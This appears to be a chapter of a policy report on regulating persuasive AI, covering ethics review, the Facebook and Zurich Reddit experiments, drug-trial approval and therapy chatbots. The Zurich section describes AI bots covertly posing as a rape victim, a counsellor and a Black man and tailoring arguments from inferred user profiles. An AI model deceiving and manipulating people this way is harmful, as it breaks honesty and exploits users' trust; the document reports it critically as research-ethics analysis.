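If a political campaign downloads an open-weight model and never applies for a licence, the regulator has no licence to revoke. The state would have to prosecute the campaign for practising without one, and would first have to discover that the friendly correspondent writing to a voter was an AI.

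## Ethics review of persuasion experiments

Ethics review covers a single study and takes place before anyone enrols, whereas a licence covers a person or firm for years. An independent committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reads the researchers' plan and decides whether the study is worth the risk to the people in it. Congress made these boards compulsory in 1974 for biomedical and behavioural research funded by the federal health department, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. In that study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades without offering them penicillin, even after it became the standard treatment.

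### What a committee asks and can order

Researchers send the review board a protocol describing who will take part and what will happen to them, along with the consent form and recruitment material. For an AI persuasion experiment, the board would also need the model's instructions, because they largely determine what participants will hear. A board has at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a non-scientist, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). It can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Under the federal rules, university officials may not override a rejection, and the board can suspend a study that breaks the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm.

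The board reviews a study more closely if it judges the risk to be higher. Risk is "minimal" if it is no greater than what people face in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. A riskier study goes to a full board meeting, and the board reviews it again at least once a year. Many minimal-risk studies need approval from only one experienced member, and the board usually doesn't review them again.

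Persuasion experiments often need some deception, since people who know a chatbot's purpose may resist it. The federal rules let a board waive consent, or let researchers withhold information, if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably be done otherwise and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must debrief participants by explaining the deception afterwards. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, lists similar tests in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She adds that the knowledge gained must justify the waiver and that participants must be able to withdraw their data once they learn the truth. Researchers who enter a community should also get permission from whoever is responsible for it, such as a school's administration.

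The board checks that researchers haven't chosen people because they are easy to find or manipulate. Protecting vulnerable people often means leaving them out. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* (Hall, Gómez Bergin and Rennick-Egglestone, 2024) cites a review in which 13 of 23 trials of digital mental health tools screened out people with more serious illness. Exclusion keeps them safe during the trial, but they can still download the finished product without anyone knowing how it affects them.

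Once a study is running, the board depends on the researchers to report problems. Hall and colleagues note that participants in online trials rarely report harm unprompted, and they suggest software that monitors symptoms and sends an alert when they reach a set threshold. A chatbot study could do this more easily than most, because the researchers already have the transcripts.

### Who has to submit a study

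The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that the health department and 19 other federal departments and agencies conduct or fund. Some institutions voluntarily apply them to all their research. The FDA has similar rules for studies of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A company therefore needs a board's approval to test an antidepressant on people, but not to test a sales chatbot with its own money.

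A product test may also fall outside the Common Rule's definition of research, which covers only systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A firm that compares two versions of an app to decide which to keep can say it only wants to improve the app. In *The emerging ethics divide*, Metcalf and Crawford (2017) argue that this distinction between research and practice comes from biomedicine and doesn't fit data science well. A doctor usually knows whether she is treating a patient or enrolling him in a trial, but a single test on a social media site can both improve the product and provide data for a journal article.

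Even some federally funded persuasion experiments can avoid full review. Since 2019, the Common Rule has exempted brief, harmless "benign behavioural interventions" with consenting adults, including those that involve deception if participants agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. A nine-minute chat about tax policy with a paid volunteer could well qualify for this exemption.

President Clinton and a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments were among those who wanted the rules to cover all research on people, according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule*. The prevailing objection was that this would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, and that most of the added studies would be more like surveys than clinical trials. The objection is reasonable for surveys, but it assumes that private experiments are mostly harmless, which nobody outside the company can check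 without review.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Between 11 and 18 January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds to test whether emotions spread through a social network without personal contact (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). Software classified friends' posts by whether they contained positive or negative words, then hid some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, the software hid posts at random.

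People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The shifts were at most 0.02 standard deviations, and word counts are a crude measure of mood. But anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, including people with depression, and such a small average effect is little evidence of how the experiment affected them.

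Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and his two co-authors were at Cornell University when the experiment took place. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project did not fall under its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. The board thus treated the project as an analysis of somebody else's data, and it had no authority over Facebook in any case. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told Retraction Watch that the data presumably already existed when the Cornell researchers applied. Yet the paper credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the research.

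The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they signed up. Forbes later reported that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even if it had, a general clause would have given users no chance to refuse this particular experiment. Facebook said it had not linked the data to any specific person's account, which addresses privacy but not the manipulation. Kramer publicly apologised for how the paper had described the research and for the anxiety it had caused.

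The journal kept the paper and published a warning about it in July 2014. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out.

James Grimmelmann and Leslie Henry, law professors at the University of Maryland, thought that Facebook had broken a 2002 Maryland statute. They read the statute as requiring informed consent and ethics approval for any research on people, whoever funds it. MediaPost reported that they made the same complaint about OkCupid, a dating site that had lied to users about how compatible they were with potential dates. Facebook replied that the law did not apply to it, and Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* warned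 that the professors' reading would cover almost any company that studied how to improve its service.

Maryland's attorney general promised only to review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. The statute lets him seek an injunction to prevent unlawful research, but an injunction is of limited use when the experiment ended two years earlier.

Some ethicists defended the study. Writing in *Nature*, a group led by Michelle Meyer warned that the "vitriolic criticism" could discourage valuable research and reinforce a presumption that research is dangerous, as IU McKinney School of Law reported. They were right to worry about incentives, because the public learned of the experiment when Facebook's researchers published it, and a company that wanted to avoid such a scandal could stop publishing. In October 2014, Facebook announced an internal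 review panel for sensitive research, but a company that creates its own panel also decides which studies the panel sees.

### The University of Zurich's covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich submitted their experiment to an ethics committee before running it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum of nearly four million users. People there state an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

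The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the person's post. For personalised replies, a second model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies each time, and an AI judge picked the one to post.

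Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by people. The team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people chose which posts to answer, while the bots answered posts that had been filtered and drawn at random. The team also discarded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 it had commented on.

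The university's arts and social sciences ethics committee had reviewed a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. Only one of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums, according to The Washington Post (2025). In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators say the researchers had cited a provision for group applications that let them apply before fully defining each study. They also say the team had approval for arguments based on values and switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

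The faculty ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that the committee's opinions were not legally binding. Swiss law requires approval for research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body, which is presumably why this project needed only a faculty committee's advice.

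The researchers did not follow the recommendations, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but the team did not tell users or moderators about the experiment until it was over. Its bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team's instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

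The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was too important to leave unstudied. They said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. This check evidently failed, since it did not exclude the invented rape victim. A committee should be wary of any plan that leaves monitoring for harm solely to people who want the experiment to continue.

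The moderators answered that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone. Downloaded posts are not a full substitute for an experiment, because they can't show how people respond to a new argument. But the draft acknowledges that earlier experiments had already measured AI persuasion on paid volunteers who knew they were taking part in research. The Zurich team could also have asked the moderators for a version of the study that users could join knowingly.

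People still disagree about whether the experiment hurt anyone. The university judged the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, said the study had caused harm and called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell thought it had damaged the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. Users had come to have their views challenged, so they had accepted some persuasion, but not from a machine with an invented biography. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, though she admits she might not have foreseen the false identities.

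The moderators complained to the university and made the experiment public on 26 April 2025. By then the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee said it had no legal power to stop publication, and the university argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer then announced formal legal demands. Public anger and the threat of a lawsuit led the researchers to decide within days not to publish. They also apologised and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised stricter review and coordination with online communities before future experiments.

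### Whether committees protect people

The Zurich committee gave good advice, but committees do not always judge well or consistently. Green, Lowery and colleagues submitted one low-risk study for review at 43 American veterans' clinics and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to a full meeting and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. Two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

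Since 2020, most federally funded studies that involve several American institutions have needed only one board's approval. This avoids the delay of repeated reviews, but it hides disagreements between boards without showing which board is right. It may also send more work to independent boards, which belong to no research institution and charge for their reviews. Their share of the drug research that GAO examined rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Private equity firms have invested in some of these boards, and some policymakers worry that the profit motive encourages boards to approve studies too readily.

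GAO reported in 2009 that one of three independent boards it tested had approved a fictitious medical device. Three boards are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and routine inspections are too rare to show this either. The United States has about 2,300 boards, but the health department's research protection office aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021.

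Inspectors check whether ethics boards follow the rules, but by 2023 neither agency had assessed whether the boards make participants safer, partly because nobody has a validated way to measure this. Serious harm is rare in most studies, and when a study goes well, the reason may be a careful researcher rather than the board's review. Officials considered a national database of adverse events that might have allowed comparisons between boards, but dropped the idea after commenters doubted that data from such different studies would be comparable. Researchers have proposed giving several boards the same mock protocol with known flaws, which would at least measure whether the boards notice problems.

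According to GAO, by December 2025 the agencies had convened experts to discuss measures of effectiveness but had adopted no new ones, and the research protection office said staff cuts were slowing its other reforms. The case for ethics review therefore rests mainly on plausible reasoning and memories of what happened without it. Legislators could, however, fix the lack of authority that the two persuasion scandals exposed. Cornell's board had no jurisdiction over the company and Zurich's committee had no binding power, so better deliberation by either would have changed little.

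### DeepMind's internal committee

Google DeepMind's Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, an internal board chaired by independent academics, reviewed the manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants had signed up and were told the truth afterwards, so they were treated far more considerately than those in the Zurich experiment.

An outside chair can ask awkward questions without risking a career at the company. But the committee still belongs to the firm whose model it helps test, and the results fed into the published safety evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. When a board member has a conflict of interest, that member usually withdraws from the review, as *Does Current IRB System Ensure Ethical Research* describes. This works if one member owns shares in a sponsor, but every company employee on an internal board has an interest in the company's success.

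University and independent boards have a milder version of the same problem, since universities want grants and prestige, and independent boards depend on fees from the people they review. The larger difference is that federal rules bar an American university from overruling its board on research they cover, and federal inspectors can examine the board's records, though they rarely do. A voluntary company committee has neither protection. It would be more credible if the company published the committee's decisions, gave the outside chairs fixed terms and bound itself to accept a refusal.

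Such a committee also sees only what the company regards as a study. Google sends the decision to release a model to a separate governance body, and a product team that changes how a chatbot says goodbye may not think it is doing research.

### Testing a companion chatbot on a million users

Suppose a firm wants to know which of two versions of its companion chatbot keeps people talking longer. When a user says goodnight, version A says goodnight back and version B asks another question. The firm plans to assign 500,000 users to each version for a month without telling them.

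A committee would probably object first to the aim of lengthening conversations, which benefits the firm but may not benefit the user. It would therefore want the firm to measure loneliness, sleep and time with friends as well. It would probably refuse to waive consent, because the firm could easily invite users to join a test of different conversational styles without telling them which version they had. It would exclude children and require a debriefing with a chance to withdraw data. The firm would also have to watch for users in crisis and transfer them to human help.

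The number of users would be harder to settle. The firm needs only about 17,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference in talking time as small as a twentieth of a standard deviation. A committee that wanted to expose as few people as possible might therefore cut the test from a million users to 17,000. But suppose that one user in 1,000 would have a suicidal crisis during the month anyway, and that version B raises that risk by a fifth. Among 17,000 users, the firm would expect about eight crises with version A and ten with version B, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Among a million, it would expect 500 and 600, and would have about an 85% chance of detecting the difference.

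The large test could find a rare harm that the small one would miss, but a hundred people would suffer that harm. A sensible committee would let the test grow in stages, with independent monitors who compare how often crises occur with each version and can stop the test. It would not approve a million-user test that measured only talking time, because that would expose people to the danger without checking for it.

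American law requires very little of this. If the firm takes no federal money and makes no medical claim, neither the Common Rule nor the FDA's rules apply. Companion chatbot laws in states such as California require the firm to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to respond to users in crisis, but they don't require it to ask permission before comparing two versions. The Federal Trade Commission could act if the firm deceived its users or treated them unfairly, though probably only after the test. Maryland's statute might apply if Grimmelmann and Henry read it correctly. If a federally funded university team helped run the test, its board might have to review it. Bringing the academics in only to analyse the finished data might avoid that review, as it did at Cornell.

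The firm could also skip the experiment and give version B to everyone. That would expose twice as many people, produce about 200 extra crises instead of 100 and leave no comparison group to reveal them. A law that required ethics review only for experiments would give companies a reason to skip the experiment. A better law would require review of any change meant to make users more attached to a chatbot, whether or not the company tests it first, and would exempt routine changes such as button colours.

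## Trials and approval before release

A company that has permission to test a psychiatric drug still needs separate approval to sell it. That approval depends on a sequence of trials that usually takes years.

### From the first dose to a decision

In phase 1, which follows animal tests, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. They start with a very small dose and raise it in steps to find how much people can tolerate. In phase 2, they give the drug to up to a few hundred patients and look for signs that it helps and for the best dose. In phase 3, they compare that dose with an existing treatment or a placebo (an inactive lookalike) in hundreds or thousands of patients.

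A computer randomly assigns the patients to receive either the new drug or a placebo. If doctors chose, they might give the drug to the patients they expected to recover, which would make it look more effective than it is. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who is taking what, so hope should affect both groups about equally. The placebo group also shows how many people would have got better without the drug.

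Placebo groups matter a great deal in depression trials. Marc Stone of the FDA and colleagues (2022) pooled 232 antidepressant trials with 73,388 participants. On a 52-point depression scale, patients improved by an average of 9.8 points on a drug and 8.0 on a placebo, a difference of 1.8 points. Without the placebo groups, the drugs would have looked more than five times as effective as they were.

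Before a trial starts, researchers choose the endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge the drug. Antidepressant trials mostly use a clinician's rating of symptoms after six to eight weeks. A rating picks up small changes quickly, but it can't show whether the patient goes back to work or stays well for a year.

The company then sends the FDA its results, including data on individual patients. The agency's reviewers redo the main analyses, inspect some trial sites and may consult a committee of outside experts. They have traditionally wanted two convincing trials. They have no formula for weighing benefit against harm, so they consider how serious the illness is, what other treatments exist and how uncertain the evidence is. Frequent nausea may be acceptable in a drug for severe depression but not in one for mild insomnia.

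Rimonabant, a weight-loss drug that also affected mood, shows what this review can prevent. European regulators approved it in 2006. A year later the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 0 against it because of psychiatric side effects, including suicidal thoughts, and it never went on sale in the United States. In October 2008 the European regulators concluded that it roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders and recommended suspending it. The two agencies had seen largely the same trials, so how well required trials protect people depends on how well officials judge the results.

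### The trials that doctors didn't see

Regulators had evidence about antidepressants that was missing from the journals doctors read. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals had printed. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, they had left 22 unpublished, written up 11 as if they were positive, and reported three accurately.

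In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The published trials also made the average benefit look about a third larger than it was. Every one of the drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, but Turner's findings show that doctors were prescribing them with an inflated idea of how well they worked.

Turner and other colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Researchers had reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials accurately, a much higher proportion than before, and the exaggeration of the average benefit had halved. In the meantime, Congress had required companies to register most drug trials publicly and post the results. This probably helped, although the comparison can't prove it.

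AI developers are now in roughly the same position as drug companies were before those rules. A developer can run ten persuasion tests and publish only the three most reassuring. An approval scheme would need to make developers register each test before it began, so that the regulator would know which studies to ask for.

### The refusal of MDMA

Lykos Therapeutics asked the FDA to approve MDMA, the illegal drug also known as ecstasy, combined with psychotherapy as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In the second of two phase 3 trials, with 104 participants, 71% of those who took MDMA no longer met the criteria for the disorder at the end, compared with 48% of those who had the same therapy with a placebo. The FDA's advisers still voted 10 to 1 against recommending approval, as BioSpace's *With Lykos MDMA Rejection Letter Out* recounts, and the agency rejected the application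 in August 2024.

Nearly everyone who took MDMA in that trial could tell they had, and three-quarters of the placebo group guessed correctly. People who know they got the promising drug may improve because they expect to, while those who know they got the placebo may be disappointed. This troubled the advisers, but according to Psychedelic Alpha's *Unpacking FDA's MDMA Rejection Letter and the Road Ahead for Lykos*, three other reasons in the refusal letter blocked approval: incomplete recording of adverse events, too little evidence that the benefit lasted, and bias in the selection of participants.

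The recording failure was the most avoidable. Lykos had trained staff at the trial sites to leave out effects that seemed "positive or favorable", although the FDA had told it to record every effect. Reviewers need to know about pleasant effects such as euphoria to judge whether people will abuse the drug and how long patients will be unfit to go home. FDA inspectors also found several unreported events at two or more sites. People who said they knew the details told Psychedelic Alpha that these events were trivial, but Lykos did not explain them publicly.

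One of the FDA's concerns was that many trial participants had used MDMA before. According to Reason, Lykos replied that the agency had known this when it agreed to the trial's entry criteria, and that previous users did no better than other participants.

The therapy caused a separate problem because the FDA approves drugs but does not regulate psychotherapy, and Lykos was asking it to approve MDMA for use during long sessions with therapists. The therapists had a manual but were free to vary their methods, according to AgencyIQ's *The FDA rejected a psychedelic sponsor’s bid for approval*. The trials compared therapy plus MDMA with therapy plus placebo, so they could not show what MDMA would do with worse therapy or none.

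The FDA wanted another phase 3 trial of MDMA. MAPS (2025), the psychedelic research charity that founded Lykos (now Resilient Therapeutics), protested that refusal delays a potentially life-saving treatment for 13 million Americans with PTSD. In September 2025 the FDA published its rejection letter to Lykos along with 88 others, and it promised to release future ones promptly. That promise may matter more than the MDMA decision, because companies had previously been able to give their own accounts of why they were rejected.

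Two of these problems would recur with persuasive AI. First, a model's effect depends on its instructions and the product around it, much as MDMA's depended on the therapist, so a regulator would have to approve the finished service. Second, the early signs of harm from a companion chatbot may be pleasant. If a user says that nobody has ever understood her so well, researchers should record both the benefit and the possible start of dependence.

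### What waiting costs

A regulator that approves a dangerous drug gets blamed, but patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that faster approval would have saved them. *Cost–benefit analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) compares the harm from unsafe drugs with the benefit of faster approval under a 1992 law, which has drug companies pay fees so that the FDA can review applications faster. It estimates that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000.

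However, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before the law's deadlines were more likely than others to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the paper's data. The two results are compatible, since hiring more reviewers can save time without making each decision worse, whereas a reviewer rushing to meet a deadline may skip something.

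How long a delay is acceptable before release depends on whom it would hurt. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries. A year's delay to an effective therapy bot would therefore hurt people who need treatment, while the same delay to a bot that sells investment funds would mostly hurt the firm that sells them.

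### Therapy chatbots in trials

It is still uncertain whether therapy bots work. The best-known evidence is the randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot built at Dartmouth College. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*). About half used Therabot for an average of six hours in total over four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

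Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users and anxiety symptoms by 31%. These percentages compare users' symptoms with their own a few weeks earlier. Among participants with depression, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, so over two-fifths of the improvement might have happened anyway. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it aren't receiving anything they might expect to help.

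Clinicians supervised every reply that Therabot sent. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses, some of which gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, whereas most of the studies covered by *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* reported no human monitoring during use.

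Kuta and colleagues made a harder comparison, assigning 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbot groups did better than the third group on one of two depression scales, by almost the same amount, but neither chatbot clearly helped with anxiety or well-being. The trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the therapy chatbot. But if the result is replicated, the makers of specialised chatbots will struggle to show that their products offer more than the general assistant people already have.

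Comparing two versions of the same chatbot is a better way to address the placebo problem. *Safety and User Experience* describes a double-blind trial in which 160 people used Woebot with either generative AI or its older scripted replies. This comparison isolates the effect of the generative model, but the trial lasted only two weeks and had no follow-up.

Trial results also become outdated quickly. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, published in 2026, tested a chatbot running on a model from October 2023. People deciding today whether to use a chatbot for anxiety have very different systems to choose from.

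### How regulators treat them now

In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, the committee was reluctant to see children or people at risk of suicide use such a device without a clinician's oversight, and it worried about selling one over the counter.

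The FDA has still not set any rules for generative AI-enabled medical devices. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes no change of policy, and it received hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The law firm Covington & Burling thinks formal guidance could be years away (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

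The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would rank each function of a device by how far it directs or replaces a person's decision and by how much damage a wrong answer could do. Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not lower the function's rank. A company would first run the finished product through large batches of automated tests, then check it with patients, actors or clinicians, and the riskiest devices might need a randomised trial. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten qualities to test, one of which covers coercive language. Testing for coercive language would catch some manipulation but could miss a model that persuades people politely.

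The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, likes this idea because it saves money before launch and catches failures that no one could have predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The idea suits rare harms, which small trials miss anyway, but it would let users suffer common harms that a trial of a few hundred people could have revealed.

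*Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised 1,614 devices that use AI by September 2026, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition. The FDA has cleared only one app that uses a language model to converse with patients, and it is for diabetes. According to the law firm Steptoe, a fixed algorithm in the app calculates the insulin dose under a doctor's plan, and the language model is used only for the conversation.

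One AI therapist has nevertheless reached American patients without approval. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA does not enforce the requirement for authorisation before sale when selected companies treat Medicare patients with certain chronic conditions, but the companies must collect data on how patients fare. One of them, Limbic, offers a voice agent that gives 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to people with depression or anxiety. Clinicians review the sessions and can take over (Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*). Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports that the agency plans to admit up to 40 companies.

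Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes the main public evidence for Limbic's agent, a study in which 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, an ordinary language model or a model inside Limbic's system of checks. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated Limbic's sessions highest. But they rated technique in a single session, so the study can't show that patients recover. Innolitics infers from Limbic's place in the pilot that the FDA found the clinical evidence sufficient, but the FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices work.

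Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis, dementia or eating disorders. This makes sense for a first product, but people who qualify at the start can become suicidal during treatment. One of Limbic's checks flags messages that suggest a risk of suicide or abuse. It scored 0.69 on a measure that reaches 1 only if a system catches every risky message and raises no false alarms, so the supervising clinicians still have much to check.

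In Britain, Limbic has a product certified as a Class IIa (medium-risk) medical device. Researchers in Dresden want regulators to treat any language model that offers therapy-like guidance as a medical device (Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health*). The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Therapy bots* found no requirements governing therapy chatbots in Canada.

### A trial sequence for a persuasive model

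None of these regulators tests persuasion unrelated to health, but they could adapt the sequence of trials used for drugs to do so. If an investment firm built an AI adviser to persuade savers to move money into its funds, the adviser would have to pass three phases before release.

Phase 1 would enrol 30 adults who know that the adviser works for the firm and will try to persuade them. The trial would give each of them £200 to invest, so nobody could lose their own savings. Instead of a drug dose, researchers would vary the length and number of conversations. Ten people would have one ten-minute chat. If nothing went seriously wrong, the next ten would have three half-hour chats in a week, and the last ten would talk to the adviser daily for a fortnight. Researchers would ask participants about worry, sleep, feeling pressured, enjoyment and attachment to the adviser.

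In phase 2, a computer would assign 400 savers to a short or a long course of conversations, with either the persuasive adviser or a neutral version of the same model. Researchers would tell them which version they had only at the end, after asking them to guess. The results would show whether longer exposure led to more sales and whether it did more harm. If sales levelled off after three conversations while anxiety kept growing, the regulator could set a limit of three.

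Phase 3 would use participants' own money, because people may be careless with money they have been given. The firm would have to reverse any transfer on request and repay any losses. This phase should also admit people who are in debt or recently bereaved, with extra protection, since they will encounter the adviser once it is on sale.

The trial should measure what people do, because changes of opinion corresponded poorly to action in the petition experiments. Sales alone would be the wrong measure, so an independent financial adviser, unaware of which version each saver had used, would judge whether the saver's investments suited the goals and finances recorded at the start. If 5% of savers end up in unsuitable investments with the neutral version and 7% with the persuasive one, the trial needs about 3,000 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers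 would check bank records, with consent, after one, six and twelve months.

An independent committee would monitor the results under rules written before the trial began. A suicide attempt or the loss of a home would stop enrolment until the committee had read the transcripts. The committee would also compare the groups at intervals. If the two versions were equally safe and it applied the usual 5% threshold at each of five checks, it would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Statisticians normally correct for this with stricter thresholds. The committee could tolerate more false alarms than usual about harm, because stopping a sales bot by mistake would do savers little harm.

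Drug trials sometimes stop early because the treatment is working so well that withholding it would be wrong. This trial should not stop early for that reason, and if the adviser turned out to be extremely good at selling, the committee should look harder for harm.

### Whose benefit counts

A persuader may benefit while someone else is harmed, so a regulator that accepted sales as proof of efficacy would approve the most forceful persuaders, even if they harmed people. It would have approved the chatbot in the book-buying experiment, although the chatbot's customers were no more likely than others to read the books they bought.

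Approval should therefore count only benefits to the person being persuaded or to third parties the decision affects, as with vaccination. When only the firm gains, it could still try to show that its adviser does no harm. Drug companies already run "non-inferiority" trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by more than a margin agreed beforehand. The firm would have to show that its adviser left savers at most slightly worse off than the neutral version did, within a similar agreed margin.

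Asking people whether they are glad they were persuaded is a poor measure on its own, because a saver who has just heard an hour of praise for a fund will probably say yes. The trial therefore records savers' goals before the first conversation and follows the savers long enough to see how fees affect their returns.

This approach would not work for political persuasion. No independent expert can certify that voting for one party was good for a voter, and few people would want a state agency to try. A regulator could still check a canvassing bot's methods, as a licensing reviewer might, but it could not weigh the bot's benefits, so it could not approve the bot the way regulators approve drugs.

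### What ten thousand people can't rule out

Even the largest trials miss rare harms. If each user independently has probability *p* of suffering a severe harm, the chance that none of *n* users suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate of harm that is still plausible after a trial in which no one was harmed. For large trials, this rate is almost exactly 3/*n*.

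The manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 participants. If a study of that size recorded no cases of a severe harm, the upper 95% confidence bound on the harm's rate would be about 3 in 10,101, or 1 in 3,367. At that rate, a model with 100 million users would cause about 29,700 cases. This is an upper bound, and the true number might be zero.

The ceiling also holds only if the people in the trial resemble the eventual users, talk to the model for as long as those users will, and are followed long enough for the harm to appear. Some of the 10,101 read cards instead of talking to a model, and the rest had short conversations, so these studies would support a weaker bound for a companion chatbot that people use every night. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but only 104 of their participants used a chatbot, so the result is compatible with harm to as many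 as one user in 35.

The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. An international guideline suggests that about 1,500 people should have taken a long-term drug for a non-life-threatening illness before approval, so a harm that affects one patient in 500 could still go undetected. Few new drugs reach 100 million users, but a popular AI model can do so within months. To bring the upper limit on undetected harm down to 100 cases among 100 million people, a developer would need a trial of three million participants in which the harm never occurred.

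Even that would work only for a harm that never happens otherwise. Suicide has other causes, so researchers would have to check whether it was more common than in a comparison group, as in the companion chatbot test. When the makers of rimonabant tested it on 18,695 people, four people assigned to the drug and one assigned to the placebo killed themselves, a difference that chance could explain.

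### When the product changes after approval

A pill that the FDA approved in 1990 contains the same molecule today, so one approval can last for decades. Chakraborty (2026) argues in *Beyond P-Values* that checking an AI system once, before release, is not enough because the system and its surroundings can change. Several hospital systems for predicting sepsis became unreliable during the pandemic because the patients had changed, although a standard measure of their accuracy stayed fairly steady. A persuasive model could become unreliable in the same way if, for example, a financial crash made its users more frightened.

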